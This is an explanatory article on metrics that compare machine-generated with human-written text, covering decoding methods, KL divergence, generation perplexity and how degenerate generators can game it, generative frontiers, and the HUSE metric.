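# Metrics that compare machine-generated text with human text, and how they are validated

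## Generated text and human text as two probability distributions

Distributional metrics for text generation measure how far a collection of machine-generated texts is from a collection of human-written texts of the same kind. Researchers use them to compare language models, or procedures for generating text from one model, on tasks that have no answer key, such as continuing a story from its opening lines or a news article from its first paragraph. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, call this open-ended generation. The model receives a short context and has to write a coherent continuation, with a great deal of freedom in what comes next. They contrast it with directed generation, such as translation or summarisation, where the output is a constrained transformation of the input.

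### Why one reference text is not enough

For directed tasks, evaluators usually compare the output with what a person wrote for the same input. BLEU, long the standard metric in machine translation, counts how many of the short word sequences in the output also occur in a reference translation, and penalises outputs that are too short. ROUGE, described in *ROUGE* (2004), counts the word sequences and word pairs that a machine summary shares with summaries by people. Both metrics work only if a good answer shares words with the reference.

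Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, gave an example of a sensible reply that gets a BLEU score of 0 because it shares no words with the original reply. One speaker suggests seeing a movie. In the original conversation, the other speaker refuses and wants to do something active, while a model's reply accepts and mentions a film about Turing. They also asked people to rate replies from several dialogue systems and correlated the ratings with the metrics, where 1 is perfect agreement. On Twitter conversations, the best overlap metric reached 0.36. On technical chats about the Ubuntu operating system, none did detectably better than chance. The correlation between two halves of the human raters was about 0.95.

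A story opening has far more acceptable continuations than a line of chat, so adding a few more references does not fix the method. Instead of pairing texts, Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, treat human texts as draws from one probability distribution, P, and machine texts as draws from another, Q, and evaluate a model by measuring the gap between the two. P is an idealisation, and Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, concede that nobody is quite sure what the "true" distribution of a natural language means. They use the distribution behind internet text as a workable substitute.

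### From next-token probabilities to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it assigns every token a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

P̂(x₁ … xₙ) = P̂(x₁) · P̂(x₂ | x₁) · … · P̂(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

This gives probabilities but no text yet. A decoding method turns the one into the other. Suppose the text so far is "The ship sailed into the" and the vocabulary has only five tokens. With invented numbers, in percent, the main decoding methods draw the next token from these distributions:

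| Next token | Ancestral sampling | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k, k = 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.8 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| harbour | 50 | 73.1 | 66.7 | 55.6 | 100 |
| storm | 25 | 18.3 | 33.3 | 27.8 | 0 |
| night | 15 | 6.6 | 0 | 16.7 | 0 |
| fog | 8 | 1.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| spoon | 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ancestral sampling draws from the model's unmodified probabilities, so it can still choose "spoon". Temperature sampling raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Setting T = 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling, which widens the lead of "harbour", while a T above 1 narrows it. No token's probability falls to zero, which *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as the method's disadvantage.

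Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, sets the probabilities of the rest to zero and rescales. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. For example, if "harbour" and "storm" total 75 percent and this is less than p, the set also includes "night", which brings the total to 90 percent. The nucleus grows where dozens of nouns would fit and shrinks to a single word where only one fits, while top-k always keeps k candidates. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same opening always leads to the same continuation. Beam search, a related method, extends several partial texts at once and looks for the one with the highest total probability. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, developers had largely stopped using beam search for conversation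 and creative writing by 2026. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) describes sampling as the default for deployed models.

The same model can produce very different text depending on the decoding method. Holtzman and colleagues ran GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model, under nine decoding settings and counted how often a text ended with a phrase occurring at least three times in a row. This happened in 74 percent of texts produced with greedy decoding, 29 percent with beam search and 0.4 percent with nucleus sampling, compared with 0.3 percent of texts written by people.

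Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, repeated the exercise with a newer model, Llama-3.2-3B, and 37 decoding settings. One of their measures is the average number of words a text runs before the share of distinct words falls below 72 percent. Human texts scored 95. The model scored 28 at temperature 0.5, 121 at temperature 1 and more than 15,000 at temperature 1.3, where it produced nonsense. Because a model's score depends on how its text is decoded, distributional metrics rank settings, each of which pairs one model with one decoding method, and Q is the distribution that a setting produces.

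### Two ways to miss

Q can differ from P in two ways, which *MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) calls Type I and Type II errors. The model makes a Type I error when it produces text that people would hardly ever write, and a Type II error when it fails to produce text that people do write.

Repetition loops are the clearest Type I error. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes, and beam search produced the name of the National Autonomous University of Mexico, then repeated it to the end of the passage. They found that a phrase becomes more probable each time it recurs, so loops reinforce themselves. Ancestral sampling leads to a different kind of Type I error. In a passage about stranded whales, it produced "umidauda", apparently a species of bird. Tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens each have a tiny probability,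 but together these add up, so sampling eventually selects one. The model must then continue from a context unlike the human text it was trained on, and its next predictions get worse. Pillutla and colleagues (2023) describe the gap between P and Q as widening with every further token.

Truncation methods, such as top-k and nucleus sampling, set some tokens' probabilities to zero. This removes unsuitable tokens but also causes Type II errors. In the table, truncation removes "spoon", but it also removes "fog", even though ships do sail into fog. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, measured how often this happens. They ran five open models over human-written fiction, encyclopedia articles and news, and checked at each position whether truncation would have kept the writer's token. Top-k with k = 10 excluded 18 percent of the writers' tokens, while top-k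 with k = 50 and nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 each excluded about 8 percent. Writers mostly chose one of the model's top two candidates, but they occasionally chose tokens ranked so low that the average rank was between 50 and 155.

A single excluded token makes a whole passage impossible to generate. If each token had an independent 8 percent chance of exclusion, only about 1.5 percent of 50-token human passages could be generated. Garcés Arias and colleagues caution that exclusions need not be independent, so this figure only illustrates how fast the effect compounds.

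Some of the trade-off is unavoidable. Finlayson and colleagues proved that if a model never underestimates the logarithm of a token's true probability by more than δ, then discarding every token below a threshold of 1 − e^(−δ) removes all tokens whose true probability is zero. But this threshold necessarily also removes some tokens that people do use. In Garcés Arias and colleagues' tests, discarding tokens below a small probability floor, instead of cutting off at a fixed rank or a fixed total probability, reduced the share of human-used tokens excluded to 4 or 5 percent.

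### Entropy, KL divergence and perplexity

Information theory provides measures of both errors. In the ship example, we assume that people write "harbour" 40 percent of the time, "storm" 25 percent, "night" 20 percent and "fog" 15 percent, and never write "spoon".

The entropy of P is the average surprise of a draw from it, −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x), which here comes to 1.90 bits. Cross-entropy, −Σ P(x) log₂ Q(x), is the average number of bits needed to encode draws from P with a code designed for Q. Using the model's own probabilities, that is 1.99 bits. The difference, about 0.09 bits, is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

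KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it is not symmetric. KL(P‖Q) grows when Q gives little probability to something people write, so it measures Type II error. KL(Q‖P) grows when Q gives a lot of probability to something people rarely write, and so measures Type I error. For the ship, in bits:

| Decoding method | KL(P‖Q), Type II | KL(Q‖P), Type I |
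|---|---|---|
| Ancestral sampling | 0.09 | infinite |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.54 | infinite |
| Top-k, k = 2 | infinite | 0.63 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.8 | infinite | 0.26 |
| Greedy | infinite | 1.32 |

The infinities come from division by zero. Under nucleus sampling the term for fog is 0.15 · log₂(0.15 / 0), and no amount of accuracy elsewhere can offset it. Every truncating method then gets the same value, infinity, whether it rules out one human sentence or nearly all of them, and a metric that cannot tell such methods apart cannot rank them. (MAUVE gets round this by comparing P and Q each with a mixture of the two.)

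Test-set perplexity is cross-entropy in another form. One averages the negative log-probability that the model assigns to each token of human text it was not trained on, then exponentiates the result. For the ship, this gives 2^1.99, or just under 4, which is about the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely tokens. Perplexity is a sound measure of prediction, and developers train language models to minimise essentially this quantity. But it penalises small amounts of probability on implausible tokens only slightly. The 2 percent that the model assigns to "spoon" adds only about 0.03 bits to the cross-entropy, which helps explain how a model can predict human text very well and still go off track when it generates its own.

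Test-set perplexity has two defects as a metric for comparing decoding settings. Truncation makes it infinite, because the truncated model assigns zero probability to some tokens in the human text. It also doesn't measure how plausible the model's own output is, because its calculation uses no generated text. Generation perplexity instead scores the generated text with a separate model.

### Two piles of samples

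With real text, researchers know the human distribution P only through the samples they have collected. They also can't sum the formula over every possible text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10^1203 different texts of 256 tokens. Two samples of 5,000 such texts will almost certainly have none in common, so comparing raw counts would make them look maximally different, even if people had written both.

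Several metrics begin by using an encoder, usually a language model, to turn each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places the text as a point in space. Items with similar meanings get similar embeddings (Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao, 2020, *Evaluation of Text Generation*), so two texts can be close together even if they have no sentence in common. The metrics then compare whether the human points and the machine points occupy the same regions in the same proportions. They miss any differences between texts that the embeddings don't capture.

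### What it means to validate such a metric

A small distance between the distributions of generated and human text may not mean that people find the generated text human-like. To check, researchers rank several generation settings by the metric and by human judgement, then correlate the two rankings.

The human ranking often comes from pairwise comparisons, in which a person reads two continuations of the same context and picks the better one. Celikyilmaz and colleagues note that this can produce more agreement among raters than grading texts one at a time, though it shows only which system is better, not whether either is good. A Bradley–Terry model turns the choices into a single scale. Each setting i receives a strength wᵢ, fitted so that

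log [odds that people prefer i to j] = wᵢ − wⱼ

With natural logarithms, a difference of 1.1 means that people prefer the stronger setting about three times out of four.

Spearman correlation then compares the order of these strengths with the order of the metric's scores. For n settings without ties it is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a setting's two ranks. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. With eight settings, swapping one pair of neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.976, and swapping two separate pairs lowers it to 0.952. *Evaluating Dialogue Generation Systems via Response Selection* (2020) applied the procedure to dialogue systems. For comparison, it also reported the correlation between rankings from two random halves of the human ratings, which was 0.87. The correlation with the human ranking was below 0.4 for ROUGE-L, a version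 of ROUGE, and BLEU showed no correlation.

A high correlation with human judgments can overstate how good a metric is. Celikyilmaz and colleagues cite work on machine translation in which a few outlying systems produced much of BLEU's apparent agreement with human judgments, and the agreement weakened when those systems were removed. Greedy decoding could easily have the same effect in open-ended generation, since almost any sensible metric will rank it last.

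Human raters are also poor judges of some qualities, among which Celikyilmaz and colleagues list diversity. A setting that produced the same excellent story 5,000 times could win every pairwise comparison, so preference rankings test a metric on Type I errors much more than on Type II. Researchers therefore also train a discriminator, a classifier that distinguishes generated text from human text, and rank the settings by its accuracy, with lower accuracy indicating more human-like text. A discriminator would easily detect 5,000 copies of one story.

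## Generation perplexity and the word lists that score well on it

Generation perplexity measures how predictable a setting's output is to a second language model. Researchers sample a collection of texts from the setting and pass each one to a fixed scorer, usually GPT-2 Large, which gives every token a probability based on the tokens before it. As with test-set perplexity, they then average the negative logarithms of these probabilities and exponentiate the result. For N texts of n tokens each, with R for the scorer, *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026) gives the formula as

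Gen-PPL = exp( −(1/Nn) Σᵢ Σⱼ log R(token j of text i | the tokens before it) )

If a text has two tokens and the scorer gives them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their surprises are 1 and 3 bits. The average is 2 bits, so the perplexity is 2² = 4.

Generation perplexity scores from different papers are often not comparable, because they depend on details such as the averaging method and text length. The formula pools all tokens before exponentiating, whereas *Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems* (2026) computes a perplexity for each text and averages those. Two equally long texts with perplexities of 10 and 40 score 20 by the first method and 25 by the second. In *Open CDLM*, a benchmark for diffusion language models, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a perplexity of about 15 for human-written web passages of 1,024 tokens and about 26 for passages of 128 tokens, where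 the scorer has less context to predict from.

### Close to human text, or as low as possible

Researchers read the score in two incompatible ways. Holtzman and colleagues argued that a good setting should produce text about as predictable as human text, neither more nor less. Pillutla and colleagues followed this reading in their 2021 study and ranked settings by the distance between the two perplexities. These are their results for GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, on web text:

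| Source of the text | Perplexity | Distance from human text |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.60 | 0 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 14.14 | 1.54 |
| Greedy decoding | 1.28 | 11.32 |
| Ancestral sampling | 31.89 | 19.28 |
| Adversarial decoder | 12.55 | 0.05 |

Nucleus sampling scores well, as it should, but greedy decoding scores better than ancestral sampling even though 86 percent of the greedy texts ended in repetition. Pillutla and colleagues built the adversarial decoder to exploit the metric, and it gets a nearly perfect score with very poor text. It picks the first 15 percent of a text's tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, then chooses each later token to bring the running perplexity as close as possible to the human value.

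The other reading, "lower is better", is common in work on diffusion language models, which refine many positions of a text at once instead of writing from left to right. Such a model can reach the same text through an enormous number of intermediate sequences, and the text's exact probability is a sum over all of them. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, explain that researchers generally can't compute this sum, so they report generation perplexity instead of exact test-set perplexity. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* prefers low values on the grounds that they go along with higher perceived fluency. *RangeSWA* (2026), a paper on making diffusion models write longer texts, also marks lower as better, but warns that a low value may come from heavy repetition. By this reading, greedy decoding, at 1.28, would be far better than human text, at 12.60.

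### Unigram entropy, Self-BLEU and the Zipf coefficient

To catch repetition, researchers report other statistics beside the perplexity. The most common for diffusion models is unigram entropy, which measures how varied the tokens within one text are:

H_uni = −Σ p̂(v) log p̂(v)

Here p̂(v) is the share of the text's tokens that are v. Four different tokens give log 4, or 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms; one nat is 1.44 bits), while one token repeated four times gives 0. Researchers compute this value for each text and average the results. *Generative Frontiers* (Pynadath, Shi and Zhang, 2026) measured it on OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data and the usual corpus for small diffusion models. The mean was 5.43 nats, and most texts fell between 5.2 and 5.7. *RangeSWA* flags results below 5 for one of its models as low in diversity and excludes them when highlighting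 the best scores.

Self-BLEU compares generated texts with each other by computing each text's BLEU score with all the others as references, then averaging the scores. A lower value means a more diverse collection. The metric comes from *Texygen* (2018), a platform for benchmarking text generators. It is slow to compute, and Pillutla and colleagues needed about seven hours on one processor core to compare 1,000 texts with 4,999 others. Celikyilmaz and colleagues also cite work in which it failed to detect mode collapse, where a model produces only a few kinds of output. An older check, which *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) calls reverse perplexity, trains a new language model on the generated texts for every setting and measures its perplexity on human text. If the generated texts lack something that people write, the new model predicts it badly.

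The Zipf coefficient describes how quickly word frequency falls with rank. In human text, the r-th most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/r^s, where s is the coefficient. Researchers estimate it from the slope of a line fitted to a logarithmic plot of frequency against rank. It depends only on word counts, so shuffling all the words leaves it unchanged. In Holtzman and colleagues' tests, the coefficient was 0.94 for beam search text and 0.93 for human text, although many of the beam search texts ended in loops. The Self-BLEU scores differed more, at 0.44 for beam search and 0.31 for human text.

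### Why a single text gets the best score

The preference for repetition follows from the formula. Let G be the generator's distribution over whole texts. (This is the model distribution Q; the separate letter is useful because some generators below contain no language model.) For texts of L tokens, the logarithm of generation perplexity, multiplied by L, is the cross-entropy between G and R. Adding and subtracting Σ G(x) log G(x) splits it into two parts:

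−Σ G(x) log R(x) = −Σ G(x) log G(x) + Σ G(x) log [G(x) / R(x)] = H(G) + KL(G‖R)

Test-set perplexity splits in the same way, into the entropy of human text plus a divergence. Every model is scored on the same human text, so the entropy is constant and only the divergence affects the ranking. In generation perplexity, the entropy is that of the generator's own text. A generator can therefore lower its score by moving closer to the scorer's distribution or by producing less varied text, and the score doesn't show which happened.

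Suppose that only three texts exist, each one token long, and that the scorer gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. One generator copies these probabilities exactly. Another always emits the first text, and a third does each half of the time. In bits:

| Generator | H(G) | KL(G‖R) | Sum | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the scorer | 1.49 | 0 | 1.49 | 2.80 |
| Half copying, half first text | 1.05 | 0.19 | 1.24 | 2.37 |
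| Always the first text | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Collapsing onto one text adds 1 bit of divergence but removes 1.49 bits of entropy, so the cross-entropy falls. Franca and Tong show that, in general, no generator has a lower cross-entropy than one that always emits the scorer's most probable text. This is because the cross-entropy is a weighted average of the values −log R(x), and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. Unless the scorer assigns all texts the same probability, this generator also has a lower cross-entropy than a perfect copy of the scorer. For long texts, the most probable text is also likely to be a loop, since a phrase becomes more probable each time it recurs.

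Subtracting H(G) from the score would leave only the divergence, but nobody can estimate H(G) from a sample of ordinary size. If 1,024 sampled texts are all different, simple counting gives an entropy of log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, whether the generator can produce a billion texts or many more. Even a perfect correction would leave KL(G‖R), which measures mainly Type I error. If a generator left out half of what people write but got the rest right, this divergence would be only 1 bit for an entire text.

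Jiang and colleagues showed the effect with real passages. From 512 OpenWebText passages of 1,024 tokens, they took those with above-average unigram entropy, picked the one with the lowest perplexity and copied it 512 times. Perplexity fell from 15.14 to 6.43 and entropy rose from 5.44 to 5.74, changes that are usually read as improvements. They also mixed 205 texts in which a passage repeated itself, which lowered both perplexity and entropy, with 307 texts stitched together from unrelated fragments, which raised both. The mixture's entropy was 5.437, almost exactly that of real text, but its perplexity was 11.32, a quarter lower than that of real text.

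### Four generators without a language model

The copied passage was written by a person, but Franca and Tong also asked whether incoherent text could score well. They built four generators using only counts of tokens and phrases in the training corpus, with no training and no access to the scorer.

Top-k IID draws every token independently from the k most common ones, in proportion to their frequency. Mirror-k fills the first half of a text the same way, then copies it as the second half. Periodic-k cycles through the k most common tokens in order of frequency until the text is full, so it always produces the same text. On OpenWebText, that text begins with a comma, "the", a full stop, "to", "of" and "and". Phrase bank-m joins five-token phrases drawn at random from the m most common ones.

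Franca and Tong generated 1,024 texts of 1,024 tokens with each. For comparison, the table includes real text and an ordinary left-to-right transformer trained on the same corpus. MAUVE, in the last column, is near 1 when two collections of text have similar distributions and near 0 when they don't.

| Source | Generation perplexity | Unigram entropy | Self-BLEU | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real OpenWebText | 17.1 | 5.48 | 0.050 | 1.000 |
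| Trained transformer | 35.3 | 5.58 | 0.047 | 0.925 |
| Periodic-400 | 19.6 | 5.93 | 1.000 | 0.004 |
| Mirror-5000 | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.053 | 0.006 |
| Phrase bank-5000 | 60.7 | 4.63 | 0.276 | 0.010 |
| Top-64 IID | 99.9 | 3.78 | 0.144 | 0.004 |

Periodic-400 has a much lower perplexity than the trained transformer and a higher entropy than real text. Only one of the study's twelve trained models, a diffusion model at 19.3, had a lower perplexity than Periodic-400. Of the other three generators, Phrase bank and Top-64 IID would fall below an entropy cutoff of 5 nats. Mirror would pass, and its perplexity is not far above the transformer's.

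Lists of other lengths also score well. Franca and Tong tried a range of lengths, and lists with entropies between 5.18 and 5.64, well within the range of human text, had perplexities between 4.73 and 7.14. A rough calculation suggests why shorter lists do even better. Suppose the scorer can hardly predict the first pass through the list but predicts every later pass almost perfectly. The first pass takes up 39 percent of the text if the list has 400 tokens and 20 percent if it has 200. Halving the list therefore halves the average surprise, which reduces the perplexity from 19.6 to its square root, about 4.4. On LM1B, a corpus of shuffled news sentences, Periodic-64 scored 29.4 on texts of 128 tokens, compared with 56.9 for real text.

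### Looking across samples

Unigram entropy does not detect the failure of Periodic-400 because it is computed on each text separately. A text with 400 different tokens has high unigram entropy, and the average over 1,024 identical copies is just as high, although the entropy of the generator, H(G), is zero.

Position-wise entropy measures variation across samples. It is the entropy of the distribution of tokens at each position across all samples, averaged over positions. For Periodic-400, every sample has the same first token, the same second token and so on, so the result is 0. Unlike H(G), position-wise entropy can be estimated from an ordinary number of samples, because it requires only token counts.

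It misses dependence between positions. Take texts of two tokens, each either A or B. If a generator flips a separate coin for each token, every position has an entropy of 1 bit and whole texts have 2 bits. If it flips one coin and copies the result, only AA and BB can occur. Each position still has 1 bit, but whole texts now have only 1 bit as well. Information theorists call the difference total correlation, TC, and in general

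H(G) = L · H_pos − TC

Mirror works the same way with 512 coins. Its position-wise entropy equals that of Top-k IID with the same list, but its true entropy is half as large.

Franca and Tong tested whether dividing generation perplexity by exp(H_pos) would fix it. The division removes the advantage of producing the same text every time. But the logarithm of the new score is (KL(G‖R) − TC)/L, so a generator can now improve its score by increasing total correlation (TC), the dependence between positions. Mirror scored better on this metric than every trained diffusion model in their benchmark. Penalizing total correlation would not solve the problem either, since grammar and subject matter also make words depend on each other. Franca and Tong therefore recommend reporting position-wise entropy mainly as a separate warning sign.

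Self-BLEU also detects Periodic-400, which scores the maximum of 1.000, but Mirror scores 0.053, almost the same as real text. A count of repeated phrases within each text, which *RangeSWA* reports, would detect Mirror, because nearly all of Mirror's four-token sequences occur at least twice. But it would not detect Jiang and colleagues' copied passage, because the repetition there is between texts.

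### Comparing curves instead of points

Another weakness, which Pynadath and colleagues address, is that a researcher can change the ranking of models by adjusting the temperature. If the divergence stays the same, lowering a generator's entropy by 0.1 nats per token lowers its perplexity by about 10 percent. When they compared three small diffusion models at several temperatures, the rankings contradicted each other. The unigram entropies ranged from 5.07 to 5.89, values in which they saw no obvious sign of degenerate text.

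They propose to run each model at many temperatures and plot perplexity against unigram entropy, which gives a curve for each model that they call a generative frontier. Researchers then compare the models at equal entropy or at equal perplexity. The justification comes from the decomposition. If two generators have the same perplexity, then

H(G₁) + KL(G₁‖R) = H(G₂) + KL(G₂‖R)

and the one with the higher entropy must have the smaller divergence from the scorer. If one model has the lower perplexity at every entropy, it is closer to the scorer's distribution along the whole curve. For honest comparisons between trained models this is a real improvement, since nobody can win by choosing a favourable temperature.

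The proof concerns H(G), however, while the plot shows unigram entropy. Pynadath and colleagues acknowledge the substitution and list among their assumptions that unigram entropy ranks generators in the same order as H(G). They argue that unigram entropy approximates the average entropy per position, which sets an upper limit on H(G). But H(G) can be anywhere below that limit, and for Periodic-400 even the approximation fails, since its unigram entropy is 5.93 and its position-wise entropy is 0. Applied to Franca and Tong's results, the rule wrongly places Periodic-400 closer to the scorer's distribution than the trained transformer, because Periodic-400 has both a lower perplexity and a higher unigram entropy. Restricting the comparison to entropies typical of human text doesn't help, because the shorter lists fall within that range and have even lower perplexities.

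Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported*, prove that no frontier of this kind can rule out collapse. Each possible text is a point on a plot of entropy against the logarithm of perplexity. A generator's score is a weighted average of the points for the texts it produces, so the attainable scores fill a polygon with texts at its corners. The best trade-offs lie on the polygon's boundary, where a corner requires one text and a point on an edge requires two. A generator that alternates between two well-chosen texts can therefore match the best score at any entropy. Jiang and colleagues prove a related result for scores inside the polygon. If all texts have the same length, then for any generator, even one that reproduces human text perfectly, there is another that produces at most three texts and has exactly the same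 perplexity and unigram entropy. A stronger scorer than GPT-2 would move the points, but Amin and colleagues note that it would still score each text separately.

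## HUSE and trained discriminators

Generation perplexity uses no human text. A classifier that decides whether a person or a model wrote a text needs samples of both, and its error rate shows how far apart the two distributions are. If the best possible classifier does no better than chance, the distributions are identical.

### Classifier error as a distance

Suppose a fair coin decides whether the classifier receives a text from the human distribution P or from the model distribution Q. A given text x then turns up as a human text with probability P(x)/2 and as a generated text with probability Q(x)/2. The best possible classifier always picks the likelier source, so it is wrong about x with probability min(P(x), Q(x))/2. Adding this up over all texts gives its error rate:

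e = ½ Σ min(P(x), Q(x))

The total variation distance, TV, is ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no text in common. The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half their difference, and both distributions sum to 1, so

2e = 1 − TV

In the ship example, people write "harbour" 40 percent of the time and nucleus sampling produces it 55.6 percent of the time, so the two overlap by 40 points. "Storm" adds 25 points, "night" 16.7 and "fog" none, for a total of 81.7. The best classifier is therefore wrong 40.8 percent of the time. The same calculation for the other decoding methods gives:

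| Decoding method | Overlap (2e) | Total variation | Best classifier's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestral sampling | 0.880 | 0.120 | 44.0% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.8 | 0.817 | 0.183 | 40.8% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 33.4% |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.650 | 0.350 | 32.5% |
| Greedy | 0.400 | 0.600 | 20.0% |

Every method in this table had an infinite KL divergence in one direction or the other, whereas total variation is always finite. But total variation doesn't show which kind of error a model makes, because both distributions sum to 1, so a model that produces some texts too often must produce others too rarely by the same amount. Here, nucleus sampling produces "harbour" and "storm" 18.3 percentage points too often and "night" and "fog" 18.3 percentage points too rarely.

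### What human ratings miss

In *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) turned this relation into a metric called HUSE (Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation). People reliably notice only Type I errors, which limits the simplest approach, using people as the classifier, as in the Turing test. Preference rankings have the same problem.

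Suppose people write 100 different sentences equally often, while a model always produces the same one of those sentences. A judge who sees one sentence at a time does no better than chance. A classifier with access to the model's distribution would attribute that one sentence to the model and all others to people. It would be wrong only when a person wrote that sentence, which is 0.5 percent of the time if half the sentences come from people and half from the model.

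Judges could spot the repetition if they saw many outputs at once, but Hashimoto and colleagues considered this too expensive. They instead used the fact that the best classifier needs only two numbers for each text, P(x) and Q(x). The model provides Q(x). For P(x), they asked crowdworkers to rate how typical each sentence was, with six options from "invalid" to "very typical", and averaged 20 answers per sentence.

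The classifier can use an average rating in place of P(x) as long as the two rise and fall together. To check that they do, Hashimoto and colleagues collected ratings for sentences from Reddit and compared them with how often each sentence occurred there. The average rating had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of the frequency. This check is only possible for short sentences that recur. A 200-token story continuation hardly ever occurs twice, so nobody can verify its typicality rating this way.

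### How HUSE works

To evaluate a setting, Hashimoto and colleagues took 100 sentences by people and 100 by the model. They represented each sentence as a point with two coordinates, its average rating and its log-probability under the model divided by the sentence's length. They rescaled both coordinates to equal variance. For each point, they looked at the 16 nearest other points and predicted that it came from the same source as most of them. HUSE is twice the share of wrong predictions. If 86 of the 200 predictions are wrong, the error rate is 43 percent and HUSE is 0.86.

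A score near 1 means that the classifier can hardly separate the two groups, and one near 0 means that it separates them almost perfectly. Apart from sampling noise, HUSE can't be lower than 2e, because no classifier with partial information can beat the best one. A low score therefore proves that the distributions differ, but they can also differ greatly when the score is high. Hashimoto and colleagues show that if the two coordinates lack I bits of information about the best classifier's decision, the score of an ideal classifier restricted to them exceeds 2e by at most 2(1 − 2^(−I)), which is about 0.13 when I is 0.1. Nobody can measure I without knowing P.

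Running the same procedure on the ratings alone gives a quality score, HUSE-Q. Any further drop in error once the classifier also has the model's probabilities must come from something the raters missed, which Hashimoto and colleagues attribute to a lack of diversity. They define

HUSE-D = 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q

so that the shortfall in quality, 1 − HUSE-Q, and the shortfall in diversity, 1 − HUSE-D, add up to the total shortfall, 1 − HUSE.

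### Lower temperature, better ratings, lower HUSE

Hashimoto and colleagues tested HUSE on four tasks that each produce a single sentence: writing headlines for news stories, writing the last sentence of a five-sentence story, replying to Reddit comments, and generating news sentences without context. They mainly examined the effect of lowering the temperature. For the five-sentence stories, they also tested a system that retrieves an existing ending from the training data.

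| Task and method | HUSE | HUSE-Q | HUSE-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines, temperature 1 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Headlines, temperature 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Reddit replies, temperature 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Reddit replies, temperature 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Story endings, temperature 1 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Story endings, retrieval | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| News sentences, temperature 1 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

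(The paper prints a HUSE-D of 1.02 for the news sentences, but its own formula gives 0.98.)

Lowering the temperature to 0.7 raises the quality score for headlines, which is based on ratings alone, from 0.58 to 0.92, close to the value for human text. But HUSE halves, because the model now rarely produces much of what people write. For example, one story reported that the Buffalo Bills had sacked their president and general manager. The human headline was "NFL's Bills shake up front office", and raters judged it exactly as typical as the model's clumsier one. The model gave the human headline a very low probability, since "front office" is an unusual way to refer to these two jobs.

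The evidence for the Reddit replies is weaker. With 200 sentences, an error rate of about 25 percent has a standard error of roughly 3 points, or 0.06 on the HUSE scale. The drop from 0.56 to 0.49 could therefore be noise, unlike the drop from 0.53 to 0.26 for headlines, which is much larger than the standard error.

Lowering the temperature doesn't improve ratings indefinitely either. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) reports a "likelihood trap", in which human ratings generally rise with a sentence's probability under the model, but the most probable sentences are surprisingly poor.

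### Cost and zero probabilities

Evaluating one setting this way with HUSE takes 4,000 ratings. Hashimoto and colleagues paid a dollar for 25 ratings, so the first setting would cost $160 and each further setting that reuses the ratings of the human sentences would cost $80. Longer texts cost more to rate. In their 2021 study, Pillutla and colleagues paid 40 cents for each comparison of two web texts, and 4,000 judgements at that price would cost $1,600. Hashimoto and colleagues found that 50 sentences were often enough, but they could use fewer raters only where the model was easy to identify. Ten raters per sentence were enough for the story endings, while the headlines needed at least 20.

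Truncated decoding causes a more basic problem. When Holtzman and colleagues first applied HUSE to top-k and nucleus sampling, both scored nearly 0, even though people favoured their output. A truncated model assigns zero probability to any text containing a token it excludes, as most human texts do unless they are very short. The model's own texts always have positive probability, so the classifier can separate the two groups by checking for zeros.

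This score accurately measures total variation. If a truncated model could generate only 1.5 percent of 50-token human passages, as in the earlier illustration, the best classifier would be wrong at most 0.75 percent of the time. But almost every truncating method would then score close to 0, so HUSE would be no better than KL(P‖Q) at ranking them.

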